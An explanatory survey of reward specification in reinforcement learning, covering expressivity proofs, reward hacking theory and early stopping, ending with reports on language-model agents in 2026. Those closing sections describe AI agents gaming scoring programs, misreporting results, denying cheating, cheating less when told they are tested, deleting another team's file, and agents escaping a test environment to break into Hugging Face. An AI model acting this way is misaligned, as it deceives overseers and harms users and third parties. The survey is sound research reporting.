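Abel and colleagues examined the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three things a designer might mean by a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The second is an ordering of policies, which also ranks the failures. It can specify whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still, which "reach the goal quickly" leaves open. The third is an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It might favour any trajectory that safely reaches the goal in under thirty steps or a halfway point in under twenty.

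For each kind of task, they proved that some cases have no Markov reward that expresses them. One small example shows this for all three kinds. An agent alternates between Room 1 and Room 2 whatever it does, and in each room it presses a red or a green button. The designer accepts any policy that presses red in one room and green in the other.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the discounted visit counts of the two rooms. They are the same for every policy, because the buttons don't affect where the agent goes. Write V(red, green) for the value of pressing red in Room 1 and green in Room 2. The two wanted policies then have the values

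V(red, green) = d₁R(1, red) + d₂R(2, green)

V(green, red) = d₁R(1, green) + d₂R(2, red)

When these are added together, the four terms on the right are the same four that make up V(red, red) + V(green, green). So if both wanted policies are optimal, with value V⋆, the values of the two unwanted ones must also add up to 2V⋆. Neither value can exceed V⋆, so both equal it, and all four policies are optimal. Abel and colleagues note that changing γ or the way the agent moves between rooms doesn't prevent this.

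A reward can sometimes meet a looser standard, which requires every acceptable policy to beat every unacceptable one but lets the acceptable ones differ in value. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except pressing green in both rooms. No reward makes exactly those three policies optimal, because the equal totals would again make the fourth optimal too. But a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green, with γ = 0.9 and a start in Room 1, gives the three accepted policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the rejected one 0. In the original task, no reward meets even the looser standard, because two policies can't both beat two others when the pairs have the same total.

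Another example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. If moving right and moving up are both optimal in every cell, then a zigzag that combines them is optimal too. The reward can't penalise the turn, because the robot's position doesn't record its last move.

When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm can find it efficiently. Requiring one policy to beat another places a linear inequality on the rewards. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm of Abel and colleagues requires them all to have equal value and to beat their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for such systems, to find rewards that meet these conditions or to report that none exist. Checking only the neighbours is enough because a series of one-state improvements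 can turn any policy into an optimal one, and a series that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour to enter it. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if the rewards can take any value. If the designer must choose from a fixed list of values, the problem can become NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

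Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, typically one with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets contained more policies or the policies in them differed more. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built puzzles. However, the policies in a random set have no common purpose, so the inexpressible share could be very different among goals that people actually have.

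They also found that a task can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. Suppose two buildings each have two rooms, and the agent should press red in Room 1 and green in Room 2. In the first building, red keeps the agent where it is and green moves it to the other room, so the task amounts to getting to Room 1 and staying there. A reward of 1 for Room 1 and −1 for Room 2 expresses it. In the second building, the buttons do the opposite, so the same presses take the agent to Room 2 and keep it there, and the rewards must be reversed.

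The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If they could also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for pressing the correct button would work in both buildings in this example. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they did not prove it. Most designers reward outcomes, though, so they still need to know which environment the agent will be in.

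### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues define a goal by outcomes instead of policies, as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onward, it always leads to a better lottery. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce the same histories, so no goal defined this way can favour one over the other. The researchers identify five conditions, or axioms, that a preference must satisfy for a Markov reward to represent it.

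Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no view on how an apple compares with a banana violates this requirement.

Transitivity requires that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefer tea to juice. Majority votes among raters who disagree can violate this axiom even if each rater satisfies it.

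Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option at the same probability. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.

Continuity requires that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there are odds at which they would value a gamble between the apple and the chocolate as much as a certain banana. A traveller violates continuity if they would refuse any added risk of death, however small, in return for a cheaper ticket.

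These four axioms come from the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A preference satisfies them if and only if there is a utility function u that scores each history so that preferred lotteries have higher average scores.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new. It concerns what happens to a preference when the same event comes first. Suppose someone prefers a concert to a lecture and must wait an hour before either. The axiom requires the wait to multiply the strength of the preference by some factor γ(wait) between 0 and 1:

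u(wait, then concert) − u(wait, then lecture) = γ(wait) × [u(concert) − u(lecture)]

The factor must be the same for every other pair of outcomes that could follow the wait. Bowling and colleagues restate this condition as indifference between two lotteries, to avoid assuming that strengths of preference are numbers. If γ(wait) is 0.5, the first lottery gives a two-in-three chance of a wait followed by the concert and a one-in-three chance of the lecture at once. The second gives a two-in-three chance of a wait followed by the lecture and a one-in-three chance of the concert at once. A person who satisfies the axiom is indifferent between them.

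Their theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that, for every event t and later history h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the discounted return, except that the discount may vary from one event to another. The theorem does not justify the further restriction to a fixed γ. Pitis had already argued that a fixed discount can't capture every reasonable preference.

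The two-room task fails the fifth axiom. The designer prefers green in Room 2 after red in Room 1, but prefers red in Room 2 after green in Room 1. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference, but can't reverse it.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the theorem as settling the reward hypothesis, but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a sense the hypothesis was never meant to cover. "Settling" is fair if it means that we now know the conditions a goal must meet to be written as a reward. We still don't know whether every goal worth having meets those conditions, and we can't find out through mathematics.

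### Incomparable values and risk

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. There may be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if a penny comes with it, but someone torn between two careers usually won't be swayed by an extra penny in one salary.

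An agent has to act anyway, so a designer can always pick some exchange rate between happiness and justice. The reward will then contain a judgement that the designer never made, and the agent will always apply it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to notice what the axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of expressing goals, but they don't propose abandoning rewards.

The axioms allow some caution about risk. A utility function can represent a person who turns down some fair bets because they value a second million dollars less than the first. The Allais paradox is harder to accommodate. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the result of an 89% chance that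 both options share, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, this shared result shouldn't affect which option a person prefers.

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour, since a person can pursue a consistent goal badly. This explains the Allais choices if they are mistakes. But if someone understands the inconsistency and still wants the certain million, the preference itself violates the axiom, and no reward function represents it.

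### Putting history into the state

Suppose a household robot should bring in the post once a day. If the state contains only the robot's position, a Markov reward must be the same for the tenth trip as for the first. The usual solution is to add to the state whether the robot has already brought in the post that day.

The same change fixes the two-room task. If the state includes the last button pressed, and pressing the other button earns a reward of 1, then both wanted policies earn 1 on every step after the first, and both unwanted policies earn nothing. Similarly, for the robot that must keep moving in one direction, the state only needs to include its last move.

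In principle, any goal that satisfies the first four axioms can be written as a reward that depends on the history. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving the utility of the whole history.

Each yes-or-no fact the agent must remember doubles the number of states, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) tracks progress through a task with a separate monitor and pairs every state of the monitor with every state of the environment. A monitor with 20 states therefore turns 1,000 environment states into 20,000. Recording the full history requires far more states. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, there are about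 a trillion histories of 20 steps, and an agent that learns a separate value for each will almost never see the same one twice. The reply therefore defends the hypothesis as a claim about what rewards can represent, but makes it a weaker guide to what an agent can learn.

A larger state also doesn't make a goal expressible as a reward if the goal breaks the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Its objective is the average total minus a weighted penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, and is better if the penalty's weight exceeds 2. The agent must remember the first reward to do this, and if the state includes that reward, a designer can produce the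 right policy by rewarding a total of exactly 1. But no reward reproduces the objective's whole ranking of policies, because variance can't be calculated by scoring each history separately and averaging the scores.

### Several rewards and constraints

A designer can also use more than one reward instead of enlarging the state. An autonomous taxi might have separate rewards for safety, punctuality and energy use. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues (2022) argue that developing and aligning general AI requires several rewards.

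Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses two rewards to solve the two-room task. One gives 1 for each press of green, the other gives −1, and red gives 0 under both. A policy is acceptable if its value is at least 2 under the first reward and at least −8 under the second. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Button in Room 1, Room 2 | Value under first reward | Value under second reward | Acceptable? |
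|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0 | 0 | No |
| Red, green | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Green, red | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Green, green | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that enough reward functions, each with a lower bound on its return, can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visit counts. When separation is possible, one reward function per unacceptable policy is enough, though that could mean 79 reward functions in an environment with 81 policies.

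The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that act at random. An agent that picks a button by tossing a fair coin in each room scores 5 and −5, so it passes both tests although it often presses the same button twice. Adding more reward functions can't exclude it, because its visit counts are the average of the two wanted policies' visit counts. Its value under any reward is therefore the average of their values, so it meets every lower bound that they both meet.

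A common way to combine several rewards is to have the agent maximise one while keeping the average of another at or above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can break independence. In an example equivalent to theirs, a courier can take a fast route, which scores 1 for delivery and −1 for safety, or wait, which scores 0 and 1. Its average safety score must not be negative. Taking the fast route half the time meets this limit and always taking it doesn't, so the half-and-half plan is better. But if a fair coin flip decides whether the courier follows its plan or waits, both plans meet the limit, and the always-fast plan is better because it delivers more.

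Whether this counts against the axiom or the constraint depends on what the designer meant. A regulator with an annual accident budget may care about the average. Someone who thinks the fast route is too dangerous to take presumably thinks so regardless of what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, so the constraint is a poor statement of their goal.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

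A reward machine is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them, and the reward it gives can depend on its current memory state. For the robot and the post, one memory state means "post outside" and the other "post inside". Bringing the post in gives a reward of 1 and switches the machine to the second state, where further trips give nothing. The designer specifies which parts of history matter, so the agent doesn't have to remember the rest. A fixed set of memory states can't count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites newer versions with counters, numerical features or a stack.

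Linear temporal logic replaces the reward with a formula about the whole course of events, built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An example is "eventually reach the goal and never enter the pit". The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

A temporal logic formula can express goals that discounted rewards can't. Suppose a robot must eventually leave a room, and at each step it leaves with probability p. It is certain to leave eventually if p is 0.001 but never leaves if p is 0, so the probability that the formula is true jumps from 1 to 0. With a reward of 1 for leaving and γ = 0.9, the value falls only from about 0.01 to 0. A discounted Markov reward can't reproduce the jump because a policy's value under it always changes gradually as the policy changes. But a formula is either true or false of a given run, so in an environment without chance it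 can't rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best. The formulas in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* take graded values instead.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, checking for each pair whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express some ranking that the other two can't. Average reward, for example, ignores anything that happens only near the start. Some of the most expressive formalisms can express nearly every ranking, but the researchers suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. One may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 48 rewards for four states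 and three actions. The researchers leave open which of the more expressive formalisms an agent could learn from in practice.

Markov rewards remain standard in large part because they make computation easier. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that they suit dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation step by step, and so fit many existing planning and learning algorithms. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning a reward from people also assume a Markov reward, because the learned model gives one number for each step. If a person's goal depends on history that the state leaves out, such a model can't represent the goal, however much data the person provides.

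## How much damage can an error in a written reward do?

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% higher on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

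Google DeepMind (2020) explains this as a shaping error. The agent earns reward for hitting targets on its way to the finish, and because this reward isn't potential-based, it changed the optimal policy. Suppose the full course has 30 targets worth 1 point each, and the agent can hit three per circle. After eleven circles it has 33 points, more than any boat that finishes, and its lead grows for as long as the game lasts.

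The reward for each target is a small error, but the agent can collect it repeatedly. If the proxy reward is off by at most ε on every step, it overrates the policy that maximises it by at most ε/(1 − γ) and underrates the best policy by at most the same amount. The loss in intended value is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With errors of up to 0.1 per step, this bound is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. The bound is useful only if the error is small everywhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy and intended rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

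### When is a wrong reward safe to optimise?

A designer might settle for a reward that is wrong but never misleading, so that more proxy reward never means less intended reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. For a given environment and set of policies, they call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

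V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

where V₁ is the value under one reward function and V₂ the value under the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreement.

In their example, a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The intended reward gives 1 point each for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. One proxy reward leaves out the kitchen, and another leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom.

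| Rooms cleaned | Intended [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,1,0] | Proxy [1,0,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1,1,0] is safe in this sense, because no row scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the intended reward. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, since the proxy gives no reward for cleaning it. The proxy [1,0,0] is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner values the latter twice as much.

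Rounding off the weights can be safe or unsafe too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together (really worth 2.5) a higher reward than the kitchen alone. It isn't obvious from the proxy which case applies.

All of this assumes that the robot's choice of rooms involves no chance. Suppose it can also follow a policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten. That policy scores 0.9 on the proxy [1,1,0] and 1.9 on the intended reward, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. The proxy gives the worse policy the higher score, so the pair that looked safe is hackable.

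Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. Over all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The reason is that value is linear in the visit counts. A small change v in the visit counts changes the two values by R₁·v and R₂·v, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. An agent that takes every action with some probability can shift its visit counts a little in any direction the environment allows. Remove from each reward function whatever doesn't affect the comparison between policies, such as potential-based shaping, and divide what remains by its length. Call the results r₁ and r₂. If they differ, let v = r₁ − r₂. Then

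r₁·v = 1 − r₁·r₂, which is positive

r₂·v = r₁·r₂ − 1, which is negative

so a small step in this direction raises one value and lowers the other. For the robot, r₁ is about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and r₂ about (0.71, 0.71, 0), so v is (−0.13, −0.13, 0.58). In other words, the robot cleans the kitchen more often and the other two rooms slightly less.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. For any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, a safe and non-trivial proxy always exists, but it may be hardly simpler than the original reward. In one environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a designer could make two of the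 four deterministic policies tie, but making three tie forced all four to tie.

They conclude that a designer can't count on a reward written for a narrow task never to conflict with broader values. Rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable too, so they recommend treating the policy that training produces as a candidate and validating it before using it.

### A test against a baseline

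Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats two reward functions symmetrically, so a pair counts as hackable if some behaviour has a low proxy reward and a high intended reward. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and get no reward for it, but it is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The definition also doesn't account for how much the owner loses, or whether training would ever reach the relevant policies. As a result, a proxy that almost any designer would accept fails the test just as a terrible one does.

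Laidlaw and colleagues object that a standard only the intended reward can meet doesn't help identify which proxies are reasonable. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues call this behaviour the base policy, and consider a proxy reasonable if it is positively correlated with the intended reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy does.

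This definition excludes some failures that nobody would call hacking. An agent trained on the negative of the intended reward will behave very badly, but that reward was never a proxy for the intended one. A mediocre policy that still beats the baseline doesn't count either. The boat race counts, at least if the baseline is an ordinary player, for whom hitting targets and getting round the course are presumably correlated.

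Whether an agent counts as hacking its reward depends on the baseline, however. If the baseline is bad enough, almost nothing counts as hacking, and if it is excellent, even an agent that has learned the task fairly well could count as a hacker. Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't require choosing a baseline. It is better suited to proving that hacking can't happen, while comparison with a baseline is more useful for deciding whether it has happened.

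### What happens as agents become more capable

There are many stories like the boat race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. These anecdotes can't show how often a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour, because people rarely report flawed rewards that still produced good behaviour.

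Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured how much intended reward the agents earned. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less intended reward. The drop in intended reward was sudden in four of those five.

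One of the sudden falls occurred where a side road joins a highway. The intended reward was for short commutes, but the proxy was for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the side road and never merged. Suppose twenty cars would average 50 km/h with merging. If one stops and the other nineteen drive at 60 km/h, the average speed rises to 57 km/h, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

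In the pandemic simulation, the proxy counted damage to health and the economy but left out political damage. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but the public faced strict rules while it could see little sign of illness.

The nine proxies contained three kinds of mistake. Four gave the right terms the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes, and only one of these led to hacking. Four measured the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commuting time, and three of these led to hacking. The ninth measured the right thing over too small an area, and it also led to hacking. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a firm rule, but they suggest that checking what a reward measures matters more than fine-tuning its weights.

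Greater capability didn't always lower the intended reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the intended reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

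The sudden falls are a problem for designers who work by trial and error, as nearly all the experts surveyed by Booth and colleagues did. A designer who adjusts the speed reward until a small network merges as intended will conclude that the reward works, but the flaw appears when someone trains a larger network on it. Tracking the task score separately, as Knox advises, would expose the flaw.

Kinds of capability other than network size also mattered. In another version of Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, both rewards rose early in training, and then the intended one fell. In the traffic task, finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the intended reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

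### When to stop optimising

If the intended reward rises and then falls during training, the designer could stop at the peak, but the peak is hard to find without being able to measure the intended reward.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. The law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The visit counts of all possible policies form a flat-sided solid. The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to move through this solid in a straight line until reaching a side, then continue along that side.

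A robot with two chores illustrates the effect on the intended reward. The proxy gives 1 for cleaning the kitchen and 0.5 for polishing the floor. The owner also values a clean kitchen at 1, but values a polished floor at −0.5 because it is slippery. At first the robot does neither chore. Training raises the probability of each, and the probability of cleaning rises twice as fast because its proxy reward is twice as large.

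| Stage | Chance of cleaning | Chance of polishing | Proxy value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the wall | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Until the probability of cleaning reaches 1, the gain from cleaning outweighs the harm from polishing. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to polish more, which lowers the intended value.

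A designer who knows roughly how wrong the proxy is can detect this point without knowing the intended reward. If the two reward functions are drawn as arrows, the angle between them here is about 53°. A step is sure to improve every reward within 53° of the proxy only if the step's direction is within 37° (90° − 53°) of the proxy. The first stretch of training follows the proxy exactly, so it meets this condition. Sliding along the wall is 63° away from the proxy, so training should stop there. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a stopping rule of this kind avoids the fall in the intended reward.

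The rule can sacrifice a lot of value. The robot stops with an intended value of 0.75, although cleaning without polishing would be worth 1. In the researchers' experiments, early stopping always prevented the fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle, and a designer who has overlooked something important will probably set that limit too low.

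Karwowski and colleagues also measured how common the problem is. They generated grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rate may be higher or lower for rewards that people write. The fall was less severe for agents with a low discount factor.

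Laidlaw and colleagues limit optimisation in another way, with a penalty for straying from the base policy. The penalty depends on a quantity written χ². To calculate it, divide how often the new policy makes each visit by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. They prove that

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

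where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each gain is the improvement in average reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward. Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 is certain to improve the intended reward by at least 0.375. A policy with χ² = 9 and a larger proxy gain of 1.5 might make it worse, because the right-hand side is −0.375.

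They tested the penalty on versions of three tasks from Pan and colleagues, and on a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The table gives the intended reward each policy earned, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on intended reward |
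|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the proxy alone was much worse than not training at all. With the penalty, the agents beat the base policy each time, though in the pandemic task they achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that the intended reward made possible. A chatbot trained on a reward model followed the same pattern.

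Penalising unusual actions instead of unusual visits worked less well. In the insulin task, if a policy gives slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. This barely increases a penalty on actions, but it does increase a penalty on visits.

The results in the table are somewhat better than a designer should expect in practice. For each task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the intended reward, which a real designer couldn't measure. But the penalty on visits worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, so the designer's guess wouldn't have to be exact.

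### Language-model agents in late 2026

Language models that write code, browse the web and operate software can exploit a flawed test just as the boat exploited the targets. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores. Most published evaluations examine the finished model, which no longer receives a reward, and count how often it follows a task's literal instructions while defeating the task's purpose. Researchers also call this behavior specification gaming.

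Models that exploit a flawed reward usually understand that users don't want them to. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code. The models showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found specification gaming even in text versions of simple grid worlds that researchers had designed for older kinds of agent.

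Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, offer the best evidence that reinforcement learning is partly responsible. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, and some models invented a summary of an article they had never seen. The models tested were all from 2025 or earlier, and every one gamed the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings.

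The researchers then compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after further training in reasoning by reinforcement learning. In every pair, the model with this training gamed more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with much of the training having consisted of coding problems. Some of the increase probably comes from greater skill, because the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat at it.

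Cheating was still widespread in mid-2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The same month, Kouremetis published *Every Model Cheats* (2026), an audit of 22 models on 23 such tasks for the security company Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes, for example by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system's files, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest passes. Telling the models not to cheat, listing what was forbidden and threatening automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of these instructions.

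The damage can reach beyond a test score. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the incident while reporting newer, more encouraging results.

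Those results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched at the start of December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The table combines rates that Gray Swan published on the tracker's front page with others that InternetUA reported.

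| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The July studies don't contradict this, because they predate the newest models and used cybersecurity tasks, where solving a problem differs unusually little from breaking into the grader. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't have trained their models on them.

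Two of the same models cheated more often on another benchmark. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both. A cheating rate evidently depends a great deal on which opportunities to cheat the testers provide.

The same post suggests that some of the improvement may be specific to tests. In one environment designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model can also recognise a test without being told, its measured rate will understate how often it cheats in real work. The finding is tentative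 because it comes from a few days' research and a comparison in one environment.

In some runs that looked honest at first, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its solution used. On a coding task with a flawed scoring program, it did much of its work outside the part that the program measured. peralice provisionally thinks that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly at avoiding the more recognisable traps.

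## Do trained agents pursue the reward they were trained on?

A reward function, together with the environment's dynamics and the discount factor, determines which policy is optimal. Training, however, adjusts the agent's policy in many small steps that depend on what the agent happened to try, so the resulting policy may be far from optimal. Even an agent that collects high reward may be pursuing something else that coincided with the reward in training.

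### How one update changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods, which developers use for most reinforcement learning on language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest case is a choice between two actions, A and B. The agent stores one number, its preference θ for A, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a preference of 0 means an even choice. One update has four steps:

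1. The agent picks an action at random, choosing A with probability p.
2. The environment returns a reward r.
3. The algorithm calculates how fast the log-probability of the chosen action changes as θ rises. This slope is 1 − p for A and −p for B.
4. The algorithm multiplies the slope by r and by a small learning rate, and adds the result to θ.

Leaving out the learning rate, the average push on θ is

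p × (1 − p)r_A − (1 − p) × p r_B = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two actions. The optimal policy depends only on which reward is larger, but the push also depends on how often the agent tries each action. If A is worth 10 more than B and the agent tries it once in a thousand attempts, the average push is about 0.01. If A is worth only 1 more and the agent tries both equally often, the push is 0.25, which is 25 times as strong for a tenth of the prize.

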